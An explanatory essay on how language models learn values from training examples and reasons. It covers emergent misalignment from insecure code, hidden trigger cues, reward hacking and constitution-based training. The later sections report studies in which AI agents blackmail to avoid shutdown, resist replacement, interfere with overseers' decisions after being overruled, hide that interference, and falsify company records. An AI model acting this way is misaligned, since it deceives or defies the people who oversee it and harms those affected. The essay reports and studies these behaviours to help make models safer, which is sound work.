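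A classifier like this can still be useful because a designer can train it once and apply it to many tasks. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) uses one to steer agents towards acceptable actions while they learn a task by trial and error. In the pharmacy, it could classify a sentence such as "He walks to the front of the line" before the robot moved. But Frazier and colleagues note that their classifier processes only one sentence at a time, so it could not take into account that the person at the back had just told him to go ahead. They add that the strip reflects American values, and that someone who swapped the labels could train a program to favour Goofus's conduct.

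The classifier also learned nothing about why Goofus was wrong. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) consider a good-or-bad label too coarse, so in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* they set out to add the principle that each act upholds or breaks. They asked 150 online workers to choose from 27 principles for 400 panels, with three workers judging each panel. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and workers often chose different principles for the same act. Al Nahian and colleagues then had a language model choose the principles and asked people to check its answers.

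The choice of principle matters when the situation changes. If a robot learned that pushing in is wrong because it is disobedient, the robot would push in when the pharmacist told it to. A robot that learned that pushing in is unfair to the people waiting would have a reason to object.

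## What does a language model learn from examples of bad conduct?

The programs that read about Goofus and Gallant only had to label behaviour, whereas a chatbot produces it. Developers often shape a chatbot's answers by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This is usually behavioural cloning applied to text, whether the recorded answers are good or bad. In experiments, fine-tuning on one kind of bad conduct has unexpectedly led to other kinds too. For example, a pharmacy chatbot fine-tuned on the ill-intentioned customer's remarks might give violent advice about marriage as well as being rude about queues.

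### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first reported such a change, and a fuller account appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for coding help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks.

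They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another language model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, and close to zero for weaker ones. This effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad conduct leads to broad bad conduct, is called emergent misalignment.

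The researchers selected the eight questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also warn that their tests may not predict practical harm. But a jump from zero to one answer in five still needs explaining, so they fine-tuned other models on three comparison sets:

- secure code, in reply to the same requests
- answers that comply with harmful requests
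- the same insecure code, in reply to users who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching

None of these models misbehaved in a similar way. The legitimate-purpose set is the most informative because the assistant's answers match those in the main experiment. Only the request differs, which changes what the answer suggests about the assistant. Betley and colleagues therefore propose that the perceived intent behind the examples, not just their content, leads to the broad misbehaviour. Here the user's request supplies the reason for the assistant's answer, whereas the robot could not see why the four customers pushed in.

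The effect does not depend on training as a helpful assistant, since a model without that training also became misaligned. The examples do not have to look harmful either. The researchers instructed a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instructions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of the lists, which often contained numbers with ugly associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when questions were laid out like the number tasks.

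### What sort of character would do this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three Anthropic researchers, offers an explanation. Before any fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text by and about people, real and fictional, and to do that well it has to represent what they are like. Developers then train it to speak as one character, the helpful Assistant. On this account, each further training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Someone who hides security holes in other people's code may well be malicious, so training on examples of such code could also lead the Assistant to give bad advice on unrelated subjects, such as marriage.

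Suppose the model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is conscientious and 2% that it is malicious. If a conscientious assistant would leave an undisclosed security hole in 5% of programs and a malicious one in 90%, one insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 27%, and a second raises it to 87%. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, so even 6,000 examples leave the probability at 2%. The calculation shows how the same code could teach different things depending on whether the user asked for it, although fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule. A short article on Anthropic's *persona selection model* compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

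Some evidence for this account comes from models' internal features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified features that grow stronger when a model trains on bad examples, including features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening individual features directly made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them brought misbehaving models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters coherent and distinct.

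Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model becomes evil in general. They measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the bad examples in the original model's internal representation. The further away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models they simply instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Changing the format of the examples but not their content, for instance from advice to code, lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average.

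A model that had become a villain in general should behave badly whatever the subject or format. But a model could also learn to play a villain who appears mainly in certain settings. These results are therefore stronger evidence against a complete change of character than against the idea that the model learns characters at all.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

The 6,000 examples fit two lessons equally well, "behave badly" and "behave badly when writing code", so what the model learns depends on which one the training process reaches more easily. The robot faced the same ambiguity when it watched a customer who queued only when the pharmacist was looking.

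Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn the narrow lesson, but the broad one has three advantages. It achieves a lower loss, meaning it fits the training examples better. It also survives small disturbances to the model better, and it has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text the model first learned from. A plausible reason is that the broad lesson needs only one general change, whereas the narrow one also needs a condition that switches the change on and off.

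To teach the model the narrow lesson, the researchers added a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for departures from its original behaviour. The bad examples do not show that the rest of the model's conduct should stay as it was, so the trainer has to supply that information.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the outcome by changing only the training schedule. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the bad examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This supports the idea that the broad lesson is easier to learn, though their search was limited and such a run may exist. Researchers also proposed this explanation only after observing emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict it.

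Soligo and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets developed the same internal representation of general misalignment, which developers might monitor or remove. Li and colleagues found exceptions. When they took the representation found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing that model's own representation lowered its misalignment to 1.3%.

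### Good examples can hide the bad ones

Few real training sets consist entirely of bad examples. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, which suggests that diluting the bad examples might prevent it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dilution removes the misalignment or only hides it.

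They wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. The researchers then related the questions to the sea. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip.

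In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the usual questions plainly, then again with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code.

| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

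In the code format, GPT-4o misbehaved almost as often after training on 80% good examples as it did after training on 10% good examples. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the model behaves well until something in the question resembles the bad examples. It then misbehaves as broadly as in the original experiments.

Giving the good examples after the bad ones worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, and 0.41% of its answers in the code format were misaligned. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to distrust quick repairs. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths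 similar, they could again push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

Suppose the pharmacy robot learns from recordings of many courteous customers and a few rude ones, and the rude ones all happened to come in on rainy days. If the robot learns to be rude only when it rains, a tester who visits in fine weather will find it polite. A tester who has seen the recordings could think to test it in the rain, but one who doesn't know which examples were bad is unlikely to guess the cue.

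Dubiński and colleagues also tested models trained on the examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. These models still did well on plain questions. When the researchers worded the questions like the training requests, as if for a class and "for legitimate purposes only", GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero.

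The original conclusion about perceived intent can't fully explain these results, because the requests had already given the assistant an innocent reason for every insecure answer. Intent is still the best explanation of why identical code had such different effects on plain questions, and stating a good purpose did prevent most of the damage. But GPT-4.1 seems to have learned, in part, that talk of legitimate purposes goes with bad conduct.

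### Reframing bad conduct as requested

A developer may be unable to remove the bad examples, or may want to keep them for something else they teach. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the researchers changed the instructions but not the answers. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that instruction was absent, but often still used capitals.

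They then did the same with bad conduct, adding an instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. It also worked on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the test) and on answers that expressed odd artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the instruction, even these harmless tastes had caused some misalignment.

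Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general conduct during training. A similar instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such benefit. The method protects only against the broader change in conduct, since the models still wrote insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers used the method to reduce emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in training where the model learned from rewards for its own attempts. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it only partly protects against reward hacking in this kind of training.

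But reframing, like dilution, can leave a hidden cue behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil" instruction and found that it also misbehaved when its instructions described it as truth-seeking or honest. In another test, they placed 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, among 3,000 harmless training examples. Without reframing, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the same format as those 90. When it was trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, it almost never gave that name without the instruction but nearly always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also raised the rate considerably.

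*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad examples to a context marked by a specially learned word. Here too, the bad behaviour often returned when the researchers replaced the word with ordinary English synonyms or negated the instruction that contained it.

Models give fewer misaligned answers when their training more closely resembles Anthropic's. In tests with wrong answers to trivia questions, Dubiński and colleagues used the training instruction itself as the cue. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% after training on its own wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them 18.4% of the time when the examples contained only answers and 3.1% when they included written reasoning about why a wrong answer was called for.

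### Changing the model's beliefs in advance

Reframing works only if the developer controls the instructions during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a model could instead learn beforehand that the conduct is acceptable. They had language models write roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on these documents, then rewarded it for solving programming problems whose tests were wrong but easy to cheat.

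After learning to cheat, the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models trained without them. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. This happened even though the documents had seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Models that received the reframing as an instruction during training scored about the same as models that never cheated.

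Jose and Stastny then used other documents to link reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, an association the model did not already have. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave noticeably more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. They conclude that documents can create a new association but, at this scale, cannot override the old one between cheating and bad character. The attempt to override it would still have looked successful to a developer who only interviewed the model. They tested only one model and one kind of task, and a larger or better set of documents might do more.

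### Some examples do more harm than others

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They estimated how much each example contributed by comparing the change it made to the model with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again:

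| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of the difference in influence. Whether an example looked harmful didn't fully explain it either. In a set that was half good advice and half bad, a safety filter separated the two almost perfectly, yet it was no better at choosing which examples to remove. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer cannot clean a dataset once and assume that it is equally safe for every model.

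Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, suggest that the effect of training on a wrong answer depends largely on whether the model already "believes" it is false, meaning that it gives the true answer a higher probability. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none of them harmful in themselves. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to more than 60% after training on the most blatant. Models trained on blatant errors gave wrong answers in conversation but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

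Blatant errors differ from mild ones in other ways, so the researchers also taught the model single false facts by two methods. One set of examples came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which it was true. The coherent world led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the model came to believe the falsehood more. The two sets also differ in wording, so the result doesn't prove that belief makes the difference, but it fits the distinction between the ignorant customer and the ill-intentioned one. A model that repeats a falsehood without believing it is practising lying rather than learning a mistake. A developer who updates a model with a surprising new fact could therefore cause the same problem if the model learns to state the fact without believing it.

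Models also vary widely in how susceptible they are to bad training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 bad datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average increase ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models changed least. But the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, and their method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture to change its behaviour. The closely related Qwen3.6-27B is the model that gave more than 60% misaligned answers after training on bad mathematics.

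The usual eight questions can also miss what a model has learned from bad examples. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but it did make discriminatory answers more common.

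## Are good examples enough, or must the learner also be given reasons?

The pharmacy robot could not determine whether a customer queued because others were ahead of her or because the pharmacist was watching. If the customer had said that the others were there first, the robot would have had some evidence. Developers of language models can likewise give a model examples of good conduct with or without explanations, and in 2026 several groups compared the two approaches. Adding explanations usually worked better, but it is hard to show that the reasons themselves caused the improvement.

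### Ten thousand refusals

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behavior through training. Three tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

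The researchers began with good examples. They had Claude generate scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though the training scenarios were much like the tests.

Next, they gave the assistant extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the answers. The assistant still declined, but it reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on the best of these sets cut misconduct to about 3%.

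In a third set, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude replies that it should not be the one to choose the number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. This set had far fewer tokens (words and pieces of words) but worked as well as the largest set of refusals.

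| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice also brought the most improvement on an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, where training on the refusals had brought none. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, so a developer who measured only blackmail would have thought the problem was solved. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training.

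### Reasons, or just better answers?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their results make this less certain. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no training. Yet the unrevised answers came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, and they presumably gave reasons too. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the judgement or the tone.

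The plain refusals also included some reasons. In one, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares answers that have less ethical reasoning with answers that have more, and the answers also differ in other ways. The number of examples does not explain the gap, since the results were similar when each set had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

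Anthropic was also testing its own models, mostly with its own tests, and it has an interest in the result. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that other developers may get different results. They also changed many things between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so we cannot tell from the improvement in the released models how much the reasons contributed.

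De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a habit unrelated to ethics. They trained a small open model on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it other kinds of question. It boxed 10.3% of its answers to these questions. When each training answer also began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

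But when the researchers replaced that sentence with a remark that the question came from a larger set of problems, the model still boxed 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences gave lower figures, down to 21.5%, so stating the policy helped, but part of the benefit came from adding any sentence at all. The "reason" here also only stated the rule. A customer who says "I always queue" tells the robot how far her habit extends, but not why she has it.

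In another of their experiments, a model learned from examples to argue against being shut down. The habit was strongest when the examples gave the fullest reasons why the model's continued operation mattered, so giving reasons can help teach a bad lesson as well as a good one.

### Stories about admirable machines

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat. When it worked alone with tools in a dramatic situation, they suggest, it acted as AIs do in similar stories from its earliest training text, many of which are science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test that supports this theory, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

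If the theory is right, better stories should help. The researchers had a model write fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, along with blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss the constitution. They trained a model on this material before its ordinary chat training. In the largest versions, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The 19% can't be compared with the 3% from the refusals, because the starting model and the test were different.

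Unlike a record of behaviour, fiction can explain why a character acts. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good "mental health", for example setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. Adding these to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

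They suggest that a detailed picture of one character also makes later examples more effective. Once the model has learned which traits belong together, training on a few of them can bring out the rest. This fits the persona account of emergent misalignment. A refusal to blackmail could come from a character who is kind, obedient or afraid of being caught, and a good explanation helps narrow down which.

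### Two lessons from the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that reasons determine which lesson a learner draws from an example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining an assistant's preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats in which the assistant states the preferences.

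The copies then generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese chats.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the documents lead a model to give a probability of 30% to a liking for affordable things, 5% to a liking for American things and 65% to neither. If each cheese preference is twice as likely under either liking as under neither, five such preferences raise the probability of a liking for affordable things to 81% and of a liking for American things to about 14%. The first remains six times as probable as the second, however many cheese preferences are added.

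Li and colleagues then used the method on misconduct like that in Anthropic's tests. Models acting as a company's email agent learned that they might be replaced and had a chance to prevent it by causing harm. The documents drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, while the examples were simple conversations.

| Model | Misconduct before | After examples with written reasoning | After documents, then examples |
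|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither documents alone nor examples alone came close to reducing misconduct as much as the combination did. But when the researchers gave Qwen3-32B up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, examples alone matched the combination, and both brought misconduct close to zero. In that case, the documents mainly reduced the number of examples the model needed.

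The researchers also took a list of five rules and either explained the values behind each one or added more detailed rules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both versions led to better behaviour than the bare list, but explanations were better at preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model twists a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations, but only to 12% with extra rules. For example, a pharmacy robot given only the rule "never delay a patient's medicine" might use it to justify pushing in. That would be harder to justify if the robot were also told that the rule exists because all the patients need their medicine.

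Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two broad ways developers can guide a model. They can give it clear rules and decision procedures, or they can cultivate good judgement and values, which Anthropic generally prefers. The five-rule test gives some support to this preference, but it also shows that more detailed rules help.

### Does the lesson last?

A model that has learned the reasons behind a norm may still lose some of what it learned when it is trained further. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' trained models and trained them further on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the model that had learned from examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the one that had first learned from documents. They ran the experiment only once for each model.

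Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a less durable effect. They taught a model compassion for animals using either about 3,000 documents or question-and-answer examples with similar content. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for the other, but this advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary training. The comparison was also uneven, because the model trained on documents had about 27 times as much relevant text to learn from.

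In *Teaching Claude Why*, the benefits of the documents lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. But that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was more likely to preserve those benefits than training for an unrelated skill would be.

### How training text portrays AI

Kutasov and colleagues could only add to what Claude had already learned about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch, so they could control how the training text portrayed AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AIs faced high-stakes situations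 and behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

The researchers then described dilemmas and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action. They had based the extra documents on some of these questions and held out the rest.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
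| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good portrayals worked much better than removing bad ones. One likely explanation is that a model trained without such dilemmas has learned no good way to handle them. The benefit also remained after fine-tuning for safety and helpfulness. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had learned from good portrayals chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

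These are large effects, but the test was easy. The model only had to pick one of two described actions, which is closer to predicting what an AI would do than to doing it. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text. Since both sets of invented documents gave the AI's reasons, the study compares good portrayals with bad ones and does not show how much the reasons added.

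OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. After the documents, the model was trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not on safety. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, good portrayals again led to better answers than bad ones, though the gap was smaller. In conversation, the model trained on good portrayals and the one trained on bad portrayals behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model that had seen neither set. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly.

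OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped simply by drawing the model's attention to AI misbehaviour. This is a serious alternative to the idea that the model learned the good AIs' reasons, because documents about bad AIs sometimes helped just as much. However, OpenAI's model was given no examples of good conduct after the documents, and Li and colleagues found that documents alone do little, so the two results may be compatible.

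### Four theories that refuse the same requests

Moral theories often recommend the same action for different reasons, so researchers can use them to vary the reasons in the examples while keeping the conduct much the same. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, wrote four constitutions: a consequentialist one, in which actions are judged by their results; a deontological one, with duties that hold whatever the results; a virtuous one, which followed Aristotle; and a subordinate one, which required the model to accept human authority.

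The starting model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests. A second model revised its answers to fit each constitution, so all four versions learned to refuse a question about robbing a shop, for example, but each in terms that suited its own theory. Each version trained on only 1,000 examples, half of which were ordinary helpful answers. The other half covered many kinds of harm in some versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts in others.

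Even training on a narrow set of good examples made the models safer in general, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment. The least successful narrowly trained model still gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

The models also picked up the theories. The researchers asked each model whether it endorsed 360 statements about ethics, such as the claim that people should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. Each model could score up to four points for favouring its own theory over the other three, and up to four more for favouring it more than the other models did.

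| Constitution | Score after broad training | Score after narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Virtuous | 8 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The virtuous model's perfect scores are weak evidence, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The consequentialist and deontological models provide stronger evidence, since they moved in opposite directions after learning to refuse the same requests. Virtue ethics was the safest theory after broad training, but consequentialism was the safest after training on harassment alone. A developer who compares constitutions only on familiar kinds of harm could therefore choose one that generalises less well.

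### Would a virtuous machine accept being replaced?

Two of the same researchers, with another co-author, then asked whether developers should want a virtuous AI. For *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, they trained models on the virtuous constitution, the subordinate one and a general "helpful and harmless" one. The virtuous constitution encouraged honesty, temperance and justice, but also autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence. The subordinate one drew on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave.

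The researchers asked the models about 779 statements on topics such as gaining power and escaping human oversight. They also tested larger models in 50 scenarios where someone with plausible authority pressed the agent to give up some power. In another 240, the agent read staff emails about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it. The virtuous models endorsed more of the risky statements and resisted more. The subordinate models endorsed the fewest and resisted least, but they were more willing than the virtuous models to help people do harm, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. The researchers explain that a system built to obey human authorities against its own judgement will also obey bad ones.

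This is a real trade-off, but the title overstates it. In the email scenarios, the researchers counted an agent as acting against a decision whether it used blackmail or merely argued or asked for reconsideration. By that measure, a pharmacy robot would count whether it locked its manager out or only asked the manager to think again about replacing it. The virtuous constitution also included an instruction to value autonomy, so it is not surprising that the models did. The researchers say that their measure does not show what goals such an AI would pursue or how it would treat people.

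They expect that a constitution without this emphasis on autonomy would describe something close to a subordinate agent. That inference seems hasty, because a person can have self-respect and object to being dismissed but still comply. Anthropic's training aims for a similar combination. The extra instructions that produced its best refusals told the assistant to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans.

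It does not always work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory that planned to remove a model's capacity for introspection. The agent had already objected and been overruled. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, though both told the team each time. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in two. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

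Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek also interfered openly, so Anthropic's kind of training cannot be the only cause. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and the researchers adjusted the scenario while testing some of them. But we would expect a model that has learned reasons and gives them too much weight to act on its own values against instructions.

### Reciting reasons and acting on them

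The opposite worry is that a model will learn to give the reasons without acting on them. Such a model would be the reverse of Aristotle's beginner, who does just acts before having the right motive. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, changed what a model said about cheating but did not stop cheating from making it misaligned. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, suggests that rewarding small models for moral reasoning may teach them moral language rather than moral behaviour, though the evidence is thin.

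Kutasov and colleagues checked whether models had only memorised the constitution. Models that could recall more of it also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so even that model had not fully taken on the character it could describe.

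Knowing that an action is wrong does not reliably prevent it either. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a company founder asks an agent to send investors misleading notices about their final payment. In one run, GPT-5.5 recognised that the payment figure was misleading and refused. In another, it sent the notices and later removed a suspicious payment to the founder from the company's records.

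Reasons may also be unnecessary in some kinds of training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The model improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas it hadn't trained in. A model that practises in enough different situations may learn how widely a lesson applies without anyone explaining it, much as the robot would if it saw the customer wait in line while the pharmacist was looking away.

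The cheese experiment is good evidence that reasons can determine which lesson a model learns from a set of examples. But the model may not act on that lesson when doing so means giving something up, so a developer has to test the model's conduct as well as its explanations. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* proposes dividing a developer's published document into separate claims (205 for Anthropic's) and testing the model on each one under pressure, in conversations of several turns.

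The most revealing tests are those where the reason and the habit lead to different actions. Suppose the pharmacy robot has always obeyed the pharmacist and always explained that it waits to be fair to the people ahead. One day the pharmacist waves it to the front by mistake. If it goes to the counter, its explanation was only something it had learned to say. A robot that acts on the explanation will point out the woman who was there first.
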